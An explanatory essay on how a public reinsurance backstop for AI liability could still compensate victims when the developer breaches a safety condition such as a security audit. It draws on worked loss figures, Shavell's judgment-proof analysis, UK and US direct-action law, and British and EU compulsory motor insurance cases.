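# Protecting victims when an AI developer breaches the conditions of public reinsurance

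## What a breach of conditions does to victims

Reinsurance is insurance that insurers buy. An insurer pays someone else to cover part of its large losses, so that one disaster does not ruin it. When private reinsurers will not take on a risk, a state sometimes does, and this is called public reinsurance, or a backstop. Recent proposals, such as those in *Insuring Uninsurable Risks from AI* (2024) and *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026), would have the state cover losses from artificial intelligence (AI) that are too large for private insurers.

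Such losses may well be too large for private insurers to cover. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, told prospective investors in October 2026 that one insurer, or even the whole industry, might lack the capacity or expertise to cover the harm from a severe AI incident, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic IPO Filing Warns Catastrophic AI Losses Could Exceed Insurance Capacity* (2026). Trout (2025), who works for an AI insurance firm, estimates in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* that any one company can buy at most about $20bn of commercial cover. Trout also found that the economy is largely uninsured against AI catastrophes, because existing policies exclude events such as the failure of critical infrastructure and cap the payout on each claim.

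A state that takes on this risk will probably want safety in return. It could promise to pay only if the developer had met certain duties, such as passing regular security audits. If the developer neglects a duty and an accident follows, refusing to pay would punish the developer, but it would also withhold compensation from the accident's victims, who had no part in the breach.

### The path of a payment

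Compensation involves four parties. The developer builds the AI system and buys liability insurance, which pays what the policyholder legally owes to others. The primary insurer sells that policy, keeps the first layer of risk and passes the rest to the state, which acts as reinsurer. The victims may be the developer's customers or people with no connection to it.

After an accident, the victims claim against the developer, and a court judgment or settlement fixes the sum. The developer then claims on its primary insurance. The insurer pays its own share, bills the state for the remainder, and passes the state's money on to the victims. If insurance doesn't cover the full sum, the developer must pay the rest itself. For example, Sellers (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO filing admits a worst-case AI disaster could be too big*, reported that Anthropic's insurance did not fully cover a $1.5bn copyright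 settlement.

Victims receive none of this money unless they have a valid legal claim against the developer. In the United States, it is uncertain when they would have one. Eastland (2026) reported in *Trump's AI Liability Push Opens Blame Game for Models Gone Rogue* that senior figures around the Trump administration prefer existing liability law to new safety rules, but few precedents settle who pays for damage by an AI agent (a model that carries out tasks on its own) or how careful its developer has to be. A model's behaviour also depends on the customer who deploys it, so a court might divide the blame. If it held a developer responsible for a third of a $15bn accident, the developer would owe $5bn, and its insurer would have no reason to pay more.

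Victims with a good claim still cannot sue the reinsurer directly. The reinsurance contract is between the reinsurer and the primary insurer, and it covers the insurer's losses. Neither the developer nor the victims are parties to it. Simpson Thacher's *New York appellate court rules that without cut through clause original insured* (2021) describes a case in which the court refused to let the original policyholder sue the reinsurers because the reinsurance contracts lacked a "cut-through" clause, which lets an outsider claim directly from a reinsurer.

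Even the primary insurer's insolvency does not by itself give a claimant the right to recover from the reinsurer. In *Jurupa Valley Spectrum, LLC v. National Indemnity Company* (Leval, 2009), a company was the beneficiary of surety bonds (guarantees that another party will perform) from Frontier Insurance Company. When Frontier became insolvent, the company sued Frontier's reinsurer. It lost because the reinsurance agreement expressly gave no rights to third parties and had no cut-through clause, and the reinsurer had not taken over Frontier's own obligations.

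Several American states have the same rule in statute. National Underwriter's *My Insurance Company Is Bankrupt But Is Reinsured* quotes a provision that bars the policyholder, and anyone else who claims through the policyholder's insurance, from claiming directly against the reinsurer unless the reinsurer has specifically agreed to it. Illinois, New York and California are among the states with similar laws.

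Reinsurers sometimes agree to terms that allow direct claims against them. According to IRMI's *Cut-Through Provisions*, such terms usually take effect when the primary insurer becomes insolvent, and reinsurers word them to avoid paying the same loss twice. An ordinary cut-through clause would probably do little for the victims of a developer in breach. Their primary insurer is solvent, but the state no longer owes the reinsurance money, so a direct claim to it would be worth nothing. To help these victims, the law that creates the backstop would have to give them a right to payment that survives the breach.

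### Why insurers attach conditions

A condition is a duty the policyholder must meet to keep its cover. Breaking one can give the insurer a policy defence, which is a ground for refusing to pay. Insurers want such grounds because of moral hazard, which Trout defines as the loss of incentive to take care when risk passes to an insurer. Trout counts refusal to pay among the tools against moral hazard, along with deductibles, monitoring and premiums based on each policyholder's risk.

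Suppose, using invented figures, that a yearly security audit lowers the chance of a $15bn accident from 2% to 1%. The audit is then worth up to $150m a year to society (1% of $15bn). A developer with full, unconditional cover at a fixed premium gains nothing from the audit and will skip it. Now suppose that the cover depends on the audit and that the developer owns $8bn. An accident costs the developer nothing if it complies, but all $8bn if it does not. Skipping the audit therefore means an expected loss of $160m a year (2% of $8bn), so the developer will buy the audit at any price below that.

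The $8bn in this calculation is a ceiling, since nobody can collect more from a firm than it owns. *The Judgment Proof Problem* (Shavell, 1986) is the standard analysis of the consequences of this limit. A party is judgment-proof when it cannot pay in full what it legally owes. Someone with $30,000 will treat an accident that creates a $100,000 liability exactly like one that creates a $30,000 liability, because they lose $30,000 either way.

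In Shavell's model an injurer chooses a level of care *x*. More care lowers *p*(*x*), the probability of an accident that does harm *L*. The best level of care for society minimises *x* + *p*(*x*)*L*, the cost of care plus the expected harm. But an injurer with assets *y*, smaller than *L*, can lose at most *y*. If it is risk-neutral and must pay for every accident it causes, it minimises *x* + *p*(*x*)*y* and takes too little care, or none if its assets are small enough.

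Shavell found the problem milder under a negligence rule, where an injurer who takes proper care owes nothing. A safety condition resembles that rule because a developer that complies keeps all its assets after an accident. The developer with $8bn therefore had enough reason to buy the audit, even though it could never pay for the whole accident. This incentive is weaker for developers with fewer assets. A start-up with $1bn would face an expected loss of only $20m for skipping the audit, so it would skip one that cost $50m.

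All of this assumes that someone checks whether the developer meets the conditions. In Shavell's model, compulsory full insurance leads policyholders to take efficient care if insurers can observe their behavior and set premiums to match. If insurers cannot observe it, policyholders take no care. Shavell (2005), in *Minimum asset requirements and compulsory liability insurance*, made the same distinction between insurance that improves incentives and insurance that dilutes them. The administrators of a public backstop could not enforce an audit requirement if they never learned that a developer had missed an audit.

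### One accident under two rules

Suppose a developer has net assets of $8bn and no other debts. Its primary insurer always pays the first $1bn of any liability from its own funds. The state reinsures losses from $1bn to $20bn on condition that the developer passes a security audit, and the insurer owes money above $1bn only when the state provides it. The developer skips the audit. An accident then causes $15bn of harm, and the developer is liable for all of it.

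Suppose the state may refuse to pay. The victims receive $1bn from the primary insurer and can take the developer's $8bn, for a total of $9bn. They lose the other $6bn.

Under a pay-first rule, familiar from compulsory motor insurance, the state pays the victims despite the breach. It adds $14bn to the insurer's $1bn, so the victims receive the full $15bn. The state then has a right of recourse, which lets it recover from the developer what it paid. It collects $8bn and bears the remaining $6bn.

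| | Developer complied | Breach, state refuses | Breach, state pays first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Victims receive | $15bn | $9bn | $15bn |
| Victims' uncompensated loss | $0 | $6bn | $0 |
| Primary insurer pays | $1bn | $1bn | $1bn |
| State pays out | $14bn | $0 | $14bn |
| State recovers | $0 | $0 | $8bn |
| State's final cost | $0 + $14bn | $0 | $6bn |
| Developer loses | $0 | $8bn | $8bn |

The developer loses $8bn under either rule, so full recourse moves the $6bn shortfall from the victims to the state without reducing the penalty or the developer's incentive to buy the audit. The state's $6bn loss is still less than the $14bn the accident would have cost it if the developer had complied.

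The choice of rule matters most for large accidents. If the harm came to $6bn, the developer could pay the $5bn above its primary cover, and victims would recover everything even if the state refused to pay. If the state refused after a larger accident, any harm above $9bn would go uncompensated, so a $20bn accident would leave victims $11bn short.

A pay-first law has to settle whether the state or victims recover first when losses exceed the $20bn reinsurance limit. In a $25bn accident, a state that paid first would have $19bn to recover, victims would still be short by $5bn, and both would be pursuing the same $8bn. If the two claims ranked equally, victims would get about $1.7bn of it. If victims came first, they would get the full $5bn, leaving $3bn for the state.

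Real developers also have other creditors. If this one owed $6bn to lenders whose claims ranked equally with those of the victims, its $8bn would have to cover $20bn of claims, so each creditor would receive 40 cents on the dollar. The accident claims would then yield $5.6bn, which would go to the victims under refusal or to the state under pay-first. The shortfall would grow from $6bn to $8.4bn.

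The example fits some developers better than others. Trout judged in 2025 that Alphabet, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon could survive a sudden $20bn liability and that smaller start-ups probably could not, with Anthropic a possible exception. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, has since put Anthropic's money on hand at $131bn, far more than that liability, but also put its commitments to buy computing power at roughly $800bn. If the company failed, suppliers whose contracts it had broken could compete with victims for its remaining assets. The $8bn developer best represents one of the smaller firms, or, on a small scale, a rich firm after a far larger accident.

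### The missing $6bn

Someone must bear the $6bn loss under either rule, and who should bear it cannot be decided by arithmetic. Shavell observed that well-informed victims would insure themselves against injurers who cannot pay. That is a lot to expect of people who have no dealings with an AI system and may not know that it puts them at risk. Shavell's alternatives included a publicly financed fund, which would spread the loss among taxpayers. Other AI developers could pay instead, on the ground that they profit from the same backstop, though careful firms would then pay for harm that another firm's carelessness caused.

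The claim that pay-first leaves the penalty intact also depends on the state collecting from the AI firm, whose assets may be hard to seize. Trout points out that much of a start-up's value lies in its algorithms, its brand and the knowledge of its staff, who can leave, and that such assets often sell for little when a firm defaults. If assets listed at $8bn on the balance sheet brought in only $3bn, the shortfall would be $11bn, and either the victims or the state would bear it, depending on the rule.

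A government might also be less willing to collect than victims would be. Victims who are owed billions have strong reason to pursue the developer, but a government might forgive the debt to keep a useful company alive. The developer would then be better off after its breach than if the state had refused to pay. In the earlier calculation, a developer that expected such forgiveness would have no financial reason to buy the audit.

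Recourse cannot deter a developer that is close to insolvency or already faces claims above $8bn, because it risks no more money by breaking another condition. Shavell considered several remedies that could work better against such firms, but each has a drawback. Minimum asset requirements shut out some firms that could have paid for the risk they create. Liability for parent companies or shareholders works only if they have money and can control the firm. Direct safety regulation works only as well as the regulator can write the rules. Prison can deter the managers of a company with no money, but it is expensive for society. Shavell thought these flaws were a reason to use several remedies together.

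## Victims' claims on an insolvent wrongdoer's insurance, from the 1920s

When a developer cannot pay for the harm it has caused, its liability insurance may be one of the few remaining sources of compensation for its victims. English law once gave victims no special claim to that money. In *Re Harrington Motor Co Ltd, Ex parte Chaplin* (1928), a man injured in a road accident won damages against a motor company, which went into liquidation before he could collect. The company's insurer paid the full sum to the liquidator, the official who divides a failed company's assets among its creditors. The court held that the liquidator was right to treat the injured man as one unsecured creditor among many. The man had no contract with the insurer, and Lloyd's Law Reports' *Chaplin v. Harrington Motor Company, Ltd.* (1927) listed this among the issues in the case. In *Hood's Trustees v Southern Union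 General Insurance Company of Australasia Ltd* (1928), the court applied the same rule to a bankrupt individual's insurance.

When Sir William Jowitt, the Attorney-General, proposed changing the law, he described to the House of Commons what was evidently the Harrington accident. According to Hansard (1929), he put the award at about £500 and called it a windfall for the company's other creditors. He also repeated a judge's remark that the best thing a man of doubtful solvency could do for his creditors was to run into the most expensive thing he could see. His insurer would then have to pay a large sum into his estate.

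Suppose the developer in the running example, which has $8bn of assets and caused $15bn of harm, also owes $5bn to other unsecured creditors. It skipped its audit, so the state refuses to pay. The victims hold $15bn of the $20bn of claims, so under the Harrington rule they would receive three quarters of the primary insurer's $1bn, or $750m. The other creditors would receive the remaining $250m, even though the insurer owes that money only because the victims were harmed.

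### The transfer of 1930

Parliament reversed the Harrington rule in the *Third Parties (Rights against Insurers) Act 1930*. When an insured person went bankrupt or an insured company entered winding-up, their rights against the insurer for the harm passed to the victim. The Act also voided terms that made a policy lapse or change on insolvency, so insurers could not use them to avoid this transfer. Jowitt said he had borrowed the idea from the Workmen's Compensation Act of 1925, which already let injured workers claim from an insolvent employer's insurer.

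In the example, the victims would now receive the whole $1bn, which is $250m more than before. But they could then claim only the remaining $14bn from the developer, so they would get slightly less of its $8bn. Their net gain would be about $145m.

| | Insurance shared among creditors | Insurance transferred to victims | Breach voids the insurance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Victims receive from the primary insurer | $0.75bn | $1bn | $0 |
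| Victims receive from the developer's $8bn | $6bn | $5.89bn | $6bn |
| Total | $6.75bn | $6.89bn | $6bn |
| Victims' uncompensated loss | $8.25bn | $8.11bn | $9bn |

The only change in the last column is that the primary insurer has made the same audit a condition of its own $1bn and also refuses to pay. The victims then receive nothing from insurance, with or without a transfer. None of the three columns includes the state's $14bn. A transfer cannot give the victims that money because the developer itself has no right to it.

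### The policy comes with its defences

In the 1930 Act, Parliament deliberately limited the victim's claim to what the insurer would have owed the policyholder, so the insurer can use against the victim any policy defence it could have used against the policyholder.

Several MPs objected in the Hansard debate. One described a man and his daughter who won more than £2,000 from a driver who then filed for bankruptcy. The driver had paid his premium, but the insurer refused to pay on several technical grounds, including that he had no driving licence. Another MP, Mr Atkinson, described a short-sighted driver who saw perfectly with glasses and had answered "No" when his insurer asked about defects of eyesight. After he killed one man and badly injured another, the insurer refused to pay. Atkinson argued that a condition might be fair to the policyholder who agreed to it but hopelessly unfair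 to the person he injured. Parliament left that complaint to the debate on compulsory motor insurance.

The courts applied the 1930 wording strictly. Lord Justice Harman held in 1967 that a victim could not "pick out the plums and leave the duff behind", according to *Third Parties* (2001), the Law Commission and Scottish Law Commission's review of the Act. He meant that a victim who claimed under the policy was also bound by its conditions. The commissions' 1998 consultation paper had already listed breach of minimum safety requirements among the relevant defences. A missed security audit would be such a breach.

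The "pay to be paid" clause in shipping insurance nearly defeated the Act altogether. Shipowners insure one another through mutual associations called Protection and Indemnity clubs, whose rules often require a member to pay the victim before the club reimburses the member. (Lawyers also call this a pay-first clause, although it is almost the reverse of a pay-first rule.) *Direct Recovery from P. & I. Associations* describes the dispute over a ship called the *Fanti*, in which cargo owners won a judgment against a Ghanaian shipowner that then went into winding-up. The shipowner had not paid them and never would, so the club argued that it owed nothing.

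The House of Lords agreed with the club in *Socony Mobil Oil Co Inc and others v West of England Ship Owners* (1990), a joint decision usually called *The Fanti and The Padre Island*. The cargo owners relied on the ban on terms that change a policyholder's rights on insolvency. Lord Brandon answered that the clause did not change the member's rights, because the club had never had a duty to pay until the member had paid. Lord Goff added that Parliament had not meant to give victims greater rights than the policyholder had.

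The Court of Appeal had reached the opposite result. Lord Justice Bingham reasoned that the club had promised to compensate a member who had suffered an actual loss, and that after the transfer the unpaid victim was the one who had suffered it. Lord Justice Stuart-Smith warned that any liability insurer could now drive "a coach and horses" through the Act by adding such a clause. Lord Goff thought this exaggerated and expected market forces to limit the use of these clauses. The Law Commission and Scottish Law Commission were less confident and preferred the Court of Appeal's view. The clubs had assured the courts that they did not use the clause against people claiming for death or injury, but one respondent to the commissions' consultation had seen an insurer try to do so.

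Victims would face a similar problem with the backstop in the running example. The primary insurer owes money above $1bn only when the state provides it, so victims who took over the developer's policy could collect no more than $1bn, however large their losses.

### The reform of 2010

Parliament replaced the 1930 Act with the *Third Parties (Rights against Insurers) Act 2010*, which came into force on 1 August 2016, according to the law firm CMS's 2023 guide to the Act. Much of the reform concerned procedure. Under the 1930 Act, a victim had to establish the policyholder's liability, including the exact sum, before suing the insurer. If the policyholder was a dissolved company, the victim first had to have it restored to the register of companies. Mrs Bradley, who developed a lung disease from cotton dust at a mill, lost her claim against the mill's insurer because she was too late to restore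 the dissolved company. The Law Commission and Scottish Law Commission examined 1,299 applications for restoration and found that the courts had granted every one, so the step achieved little except delay and expense.

A victim can now sue the insurer directly and settle both the policyholder's liability and the insurer's duty to pay in one case. Victims can also demand details of the policy, including any dispute over cover, and the recipient has 28 days to answer. This would help after an AI accident, when victims would want to know early whether the developer's cover was worth pursuing.

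Parliament changed much less about the defences. The Ministry of Justice's *Third Parties (Rights against Insurers) Act 2010 Explanatory Notes* (2010) list three exceptions:

- A victim can meet a condition on the policyholder's behalf, for example by notifying the insurer of the claim in time.
- An insurer cannot insist on information or assistance from a policyholder who has died or a company that has dissolved.
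- An insurer cannot rely on a pay to be paid clause, except in marine insurance, where the ban covers only death and personal injury.

None of these would help victims if the policyholder missed an audit. Victims cannot carry out the audit themselves after the accident, and insurers keep every defence outside the list. Insurers may also deduct any premiums the policyholder still owes from what they pay victims.

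The Law Commission and Scottish Law Commission had considered going further, for example by restricting insurers' defences where insurance was compulsory or where the victim had died or suffered injury. Many of those they consulted agreed that insurers could escape liability too easily, but most thought that a reform of victims' rights on insolvency was too narrow a place to fix this, and that victims should be subject to the same insurance law as policyholders. That view is consistent, but treats the victim as someone who takes over the policyholder's bargain. A victim of an AI accident might object that they never made the bargain and had no way to enforce the audit.

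The commissions also kept the rule of "first come, first served" for cases where many victims claim on a limited policy, because they thought a statutory scheme for sharing the money would be complex, slow and costly. After a $15bn accident, the quickest claimants could therefore exhaust the $1bn of primary cover before others had proved their losses.

### Direct action in the United States

American states set their own rules on when a victim may claim from the wrongdoer's insurer, a right known as direct action. New York requires liability policies to provide that the policyholder's insolvency does not release the insurer, according to the statutory text published by Justia. But the victim must win a judgment against the policyholder, serve it on the insurer and wait 30 days for payment before bringing a direct action, as a New York appellate court explained in a decision published by FindLaw.

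The victim then takes the policyholder's legal position and faces the insurer's defences, as the law firm Traub Lieberman noted in discussing *DeLuca v. RLI*. The insurer in that case argued that its policyholder had failed to cooperate, and the court required it to show, among other things, that it had tried diligently to obtain that cooperation. A heavy burden of proof gives victims some protection from such a defence, but it would help them little if a developer had clearly missed its audit.

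Louisiana used to let victims sue the insurer together with the policyholder from the outset, and sue the insurer alone in certain cases, such as the policyholder's bankruptcy, according to the Louisiana Legislature's *Résumé Digest Act 275 (HB 337)* (2024). Lawmakers restricted this right from 1 August 2024. *A Changing Tide*, by the law firm Leake & Andersson, explains that victims can now sue an insurer directly only in seven circumstances. Bankruptcy remains one of them, and LAMMICO's *Direct Action Statute*, a guide from an insurer of healthcare providers, also lists the policyholder's death and failure to respond to a lawsuit. The change therefore matters most to people harmed by a solvent developer, because those harmed by a bankrupt one can still sue its insurer directly.

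Wisconsin has kept a broad right for victims to claim directly against a wrongdoer's insurer. Under the statute reproduced in Justia's *Direct action against insurer* (2023), a liability insurer is liable to the victims of its policyholder's negligence up to the policy limit, even before any judgment against the policyholder. The state's Supreme Court applied this right broadly in a 4–3 decision reported by InsureReinsure, holding that an insurer could lose by default even though its policyholders had denied liability in time. The three dissenters thought that an insurer should be liable only to people entitled to recover from the policyholder.

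Disputes over cover can still arise in a Wisconsin case, but the court can decide them in the same action under the procedural rules in *Civil Procedure — Parties*. An early right to sue therefore saves time but leaves the insurer's defences in place. It also doesn't guarantee each victim an equal share of the policy. In one case, an insurer with too little cover settled with two of four claimants, and a Wisconsin court refused the other two's demand for a proportional share, according to the National Law Review's *Wisconsin Court of Appeals grapples with the problem posed by multiple claimants*.

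A neighbouring Wisconsin provision, more relevant to safety conditions, bars aircraft liability insurers from denying cover because the aircraft was flying in violation of air regulations, according to the text published by the Wisconsin Legislature. To protect victims of a developer in breach, legislators could write a similar rule for security audits.

### Reaching the reinsurer

All these rights are against the wrongdoer's own insurer. In a public backstop, the state holds most of the money as reinsurer, one contract further from the victim. Parliament excluded reinsurance from both the 1930 and 2010 Acts. The Law Commission and Scottish Law Commission reported that people they consulted had said reinsurance was complex and that it was difficult to match each claim to the right contract. That objection is weaker for a backstop in which each developer's policy has a single reinsurance contract,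 with the state.

If the primary insurer fails, the Harrington problem can recur. IRMI's *Insurer Insolvency and Reinsurance* explains that reinsurance contracts typically require payment to the failed insurer's receiver for the benefit of all its creditors. The victims of one developer would then share the state's money with everyone else the insurer owed.

A cut-through clause can prevent this by keeping the money out of the failed insurer's estate. Insurers with weak credit ratings use such clauses to attract large commercial customers, according to IRMI's *Cut-Through Provisions in Reinsurance Agreements*. The beneficiary is normally the policyholder, which for an AI backstop would be the developer. Courts also require specific and clear wording, as Simpson Thacher noted, so victims could not count on a judge to infer a right from a contract that did not mention them.

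A statute could instead give victims this right. It would have to name them as the people the state must pay, and let them claim while the primary insurer is still solvent. The second step has a precedent. According to Insurance Law Monthly's *Reinsurance*, the cut-through clause in *Randgold Resources v Santam*, a 2018 English case, did not depend on insolvency.

Copying the 1930 wording would not preserve this right after the developer's breach, because the state would owe victims only what it owed the insurer. An express right to payment despite the breach would let the victims in the running example claim $14bn.

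The state would need protection against paying the same loss twice. Under the Ohio law reproduced in Trellis' *Reducing recovery from reinsurer*, a reinsurer that pays a claimant directly may still owe the money to the failed insurer's estate unless a written agreement provides for the direct payment. English lawyers have not settled whether a cut-through clause binds the insurer's liquidator. The backstop law should therefore provide that every dollar the state pays a victim reduces what the state owes the insurer by a dollar, even if the insurer is in liquidation.

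Victims would also need a practical way to enforce the right. The British model of a single case, with early access to information about the cover, would suit them well. In the United States, Congress would have to waive the federal government's immunity from such suits. Legislators would also need a rule for accidents whose losses exceed the backstop. If an accident caused $25bn of losses and the cover was $20bn, proportional sharing would give every victim 80 cents on the dollar, while "first come, first served" could pay some in full and leave others with nothing from the insurance.

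## Compulsory motor insurance, from 1930

The MPs who complained in 1929 that insurers could refuse to pay accident victims used road accidents as their examples. Britain made motor insurance compulsory in 1930. In 1934 Parliament gave victims a right to payment from the driver's insurer, regardless of the driver's own rights under the policy.

The current rules are in the Road Traffic Act 1988. Part VI makes it an offence to drive on a road without insurance against liability for death, injury and property damage. Section 148 cancels certain restrictions in the policy, section 151 makes the insurer pay a judgment the victim has won, and section 152 lists the exceptions. Under these rules, the insurer compensates the victim first and can then seek to recover the money from the driver.

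### Restrictions that cannot defeat a victim

Section 148 covers restrictions based on the driver's age or health, the condition of the vehicle, the number of passengers, the weight of the load, the time or area of use, and a few similar matters. Suppose a policy covers a car only while its brakes are in good order, and a driver with worn brakes hits a pedestrian. The insurer must pay the pedestrian as if the restriction did not exist. It can then recover from the driver any amount it paid only because of section 148. The restriction still applies to losses outside the compulsory cover, such as damage to the driver's own car.

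The section also covers conditions on what the policyholder must do after an accident, such as reporting it promptly. If the policyholder breaks one, the breach cannot defeat the victim's claim, although the policy may require the policyholder to repay the insurer. This is more generous to victims than the 2010 Act on insolvent wrongdoers, which lets them meet such a condition themselves but does not generally excuse them from it.

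The weakness of section 148 is that its list is closed. It omits the purpose of a journey, for example, so an insurer can still limit cover to "social, domestic and pleasure" use. RoadPeace, a charity for road crash victims, challenged the rules that allow such limits in *RoadPeace v Secretary of State for Transport*.

A missed security audit is most like a fault in the condition of the vehicle. But if a backstop law cancelled only the defence based on that kind of fault, an insurer might still avoid paying victims by using another, perhaps that the developer had released its model for a use the policy did not cover. A safer law would cancel every defence based on the developer's conduct and then list any exceptions.

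### The duty to pay a judgment

Section 151 is broader than section 148 because it applies even if the insurer is entitled to cancel the whole policy, or has already done so. A claim proceeds in four steps:

1. The victim sues the driver and notifies the insurer no later than seven days after starting the case.
2. The court gives judgment against the driver for a liability that the law requires the policy to cover.
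3. The insurer pays the full award for death or injury, with interest and costs, and pays for property damage up to £1.2m per accident.
4. The insurer recovers from the driver any amount above what it would have owed under the policy without section 151.

The section also stops an insurer from relying on the driver's lack of a licence, one of the defences MPs had complained about in 1929.

In the running example, a rule like section 151 would have to bind the state as well as the primary insurer. If it bound only the insurer and left the reinsurance contract unchanged, the insurer would owe the victims $15bn and the state could still refuse to reimburse it. Even if the insurer collected the developer's entire $8bn, it would lose $7bn instead of $1bn. It might fail before paying everyone, and other insurers would have good reason to stop selling the cover.

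Section 151 also protects victims when the policy does not cover the driver. If a thief takes an insured car and injures a pedestrian, the car's insurer must generally pay as though the policy covered every driver. It can recover the money from the thief, but from the policyholder only if they caused or permitted the use of the car. A passenger who knew the car was stolen when they got in normally has no claim.

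A thief might similarly copy a developer's model weights, the numbers that make up a trained AI model, and use them to cause harm. Under a rule modelled on section 151, the victims would be paid, but the state could not recover the money from a developer that had merely guarded the weights badly. Legislators who wanted developers to invest in security would have to add a right to recover in such cases.

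The property limit, £1.2m per crash, is a precedent for sharing out the backstop when losses exceed it. If two shopkeepers each win £1.2m after the same crash, each receives £600,000. But if the insurer has already paid the first in full, the second receives nothing.

The formula therefore works well only if the insurer can estimate the total early. In the earlier case of a $25bn accident with a $20bn limit, the state might at first expect losses of only $20bn and pay the first $10bn of claims in full. The remaining $15bn of claims would be worth $12bn at 80 cents on the dollar, but the state would have only $10bn left. To avoid this, it could make partial payments until it knew the size of the loss.

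### From drunk drivers to false statements

European law was broader than section 148. A series of European Union (EU) directives, which member states must put into effect through their own legislation, made motor insurance compulsory and stopped insurers from using certain exclusions against victims. One such exclusion covered drivers who broke legal requirements on the vehicle's condition and safety. The EU's top court later treated the listed exclusions as examples of a general rule.

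In *Criminal proceedings against Rafael Ruiz Bernáldez* (1996), a court in Seville asked the Court of Justice of the European Union whether compulsory insurance could exclude damage caused by drunk drivers. The directives did not mention drunkenness. The Court of Justice held that an insurer could not use such an exclusion to refuse compensation to victims, because victims would then be treated differently depending on where in Europe the accident happened. The exclusion could still give the insurer a right to recover the compensation from the policyholder.

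Recourse becomes harder to justify when the person who broke the rules is also the victim. In *Churchill Insurance Company Limited v Benjamin Wilkinson* (Court of Justice of the European Union, 2011), Wilkinson was insured to drive a car but let a friend who was not insured drive it. The friend lost control, and Wilkinson, a passenger, was severely injured. His insurer accepted that it had to compensate him under section 151, but claimed the same amount back because he had permitted the uninsured driving, so the two payments would have cancelled out.

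The court heard his case together with that of Tracy Evans, who was a passenger on her own motorcycle when a friend drove it into the back of a lorry. Wilkinson had known that his friend was uninsured, whereas Evans had not thought about it. The court held that this difference did not matter. National law could not automatically deprive insured passengers of compensation because they had allowed an uninsured person to drive. A court could limit the compensation only in exceptional circumstances, after looking at the particular case.

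In *Wilkinson v Fitzgerald and Churchill Insurance Company Ltd* (2012), the English Court of Appeal then kept the insurer's right to recover but held that any recovery must be proportionate and depend on the circumstances.

The same problem could arise with AI if a company switched off a model's safeguards, in breach of the terms of cover, and then suffered losses when the model damaged its systems. It would be pointless for the state to pay the company and then reclaim every dollar, but if the state reclaimed nothing, the company would escape the consequences of its breach. A proportionate reduction is fairer than either, but the company could not know its size in advance.

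False statements raise a different difficulty, because they may mean there was never a valid contract. The Court of Justice of the European Union's *Asunto C-287/16* (2017), usually known as *Fidelidade*, concerned a 2004 crash in Portugal between a car and a motorcycle that killed both drivers. A Swiss insurance body paid €285,980.54 to the motorcyclist's family and sought reimbursement from the car's owner and the Portuguese compensation fund. Both answered that the car had been insured with the company now called Fidelidade. Fidelidade replied that the contract was void, because the person who took out the policy had falsely claimed to be the car's owner and usual driver.

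The Portuguese trial court and the appeal court in Porto both held that the contract was invalid. The trial court allowed the insurer to rely on this against the victims, but the appeal court did not. Like the appeal court, the Court of Justice held that an insurer that had sold a policy on the basis of false statements could not use them to avoid its duty to people injured by the vehicle.

The rule now protects even a victim who made the false statement, unless the victim is abusing their rights, according to Agence Europe's report on a September 2024 judgment, *Court of Justice of European Union rules that insurance company cannot refuse*.

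The *Fidelidade* rule matters for AI because a developer might conceal a failed audit as well as skip one. Without the rule, the insurer could treat the policy as void from the start, and victims would have the least protection when the developer had been most dishonest.

### A late escape for British insurers

Section 152 put British law in conflict with *Fidelidade*. It let an insurer avoid its duty under section 151 by getting a court to declare that the policyholder had obtained the policy through a false statement or by withholding a material fact. The insurer could start that action up to three months after the victim's case had begun, so it could collect premiums, wait for an expensive accident and only then check the original application for errors. An insurer could have used the false statement of the short-sighted driver of 1929, who had denied any defect of eyesight, in this way.

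Daniel Colley, for example, suffered catastrophic injuries in March 2015 as a passenger in a car driven by Dylan Shuker, according to *Colley v Motor Insurers' Bureau* (Court of Appeal, 2022). Shuker's father had bought the policy and wrongly stated that he was the car's registered keeper and that only he and his partner would drive it. Fifteen months after the accident, the insurer obtained a declaration that it could avoid the policy, which released it from any duty to pay Colley.

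Colley sued the insurer anyway, relying on EU law, and lost in 2019. The government accepted that section 152 breached the directive, but the directive bound the state, so a court could not enforce it against a private insurer. He then claimed against the Motor Insurers' Bureau, the industry body that compensates victims of uninsured drivers. In March 2022, seven years after the accident, the Court of Appeal found the Bureau liable because it counted as part of the state for this purpose.

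The government closed this escape route with *The Motor Vehicles (Compulsory Insurance) (Miscellaneous Amendments) Regulations 2019*. Since 1 November 2019, an insurer can rely on a declaration only if it obtained the declaration before the accident. The change did not help Colley, because the regulations preserved the effect of declarations made before that date.

An AI backstop could use the same dividing line. Before an accident, the state could end the cover of a developer that had missed an audit or lied about one. If the state discovered the breach after an accident, it would still have to pay the victims but could seek to recover the money from the developer. This would encourage administrators to check compliance early, since checking late would no longer save them any money.

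The rule would still not protect people harmed after the state ended a developer's cover. If the developer kept operating, those people would have no insurance to claim on. The state would have to stop the developer from operating without cover, or provide another source of compensation.

European lawmakers considered a different way to deal with an insurer's defences. In *Colley*, the Court of Appeal set out the Motor Insurers' Bureau's account of the drafting history. In 1980 the European Commission proposed treating a vehicle as uninsured whenever its insurer could lawfully refuse to pay, so that a national fund would compensate the victim. The European Parliament preferred to cancel specific exclusions and make the insurer pay. The Commission wanted to keep its proposal for any remaining cases, but the Council, which represents the member states, left it out of the final directive.

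Whether the insurer or a fund pays affects who pursues the wrongdoer. An insurer that must pay has a financial reason to check its policyholders beforehand and pursue them afterwards. If a fund pays, the insurer keeps its premium without paying the claim. In an AI backstop, the state would ideally make the primary insurer bear some of the cost of a breach, since the insurer is better placed than the victims to notice a missed audit.

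### Deliberate harm

Deliberate harm is a difficult case for a pay-first rule. Insurers have a strong reason to exclude it, because nobody should be able to buy cover for an attack they plan to carry out. But it makes no difference to the person hit by the car whether the driver was careless or acted deliberately.

British motor law may allow insurers to exclude deliberate harm. Section 148 does not list such an exclusion among the restrictions it cancels, and when an insured driver causes the harm, section 151 applies only to liabilities covered by the terms of the policy. Motor insurers relied on this kind of argument in *Bristol Alliance v Williams*, after a driver crashed into a store. The store's property insurers, claiming in the owners' name, planned to use section 151 to make his motor insurers pay, according to a High Court judgment published by The National Archives. According to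 the notes on related cases in *Criminal proceedings against Ruiz Bernaldez*, the motor insurers argued that he had crashed deliberately.

The dispute also shows that a pay-first rule may benefit other insurers. The real claimant was an insurer that had already accepted premiums to cover the store. After a $15bn AI accident, many claims might come from property and business insurers in the same position. Legislators could decide that public money should go first to people and firms with no insurance of their own. In the running example, if other insurers had already paid $5bn of the losses and could not claim that money from the backstop, the state would pay $9bn instead of $14bn.

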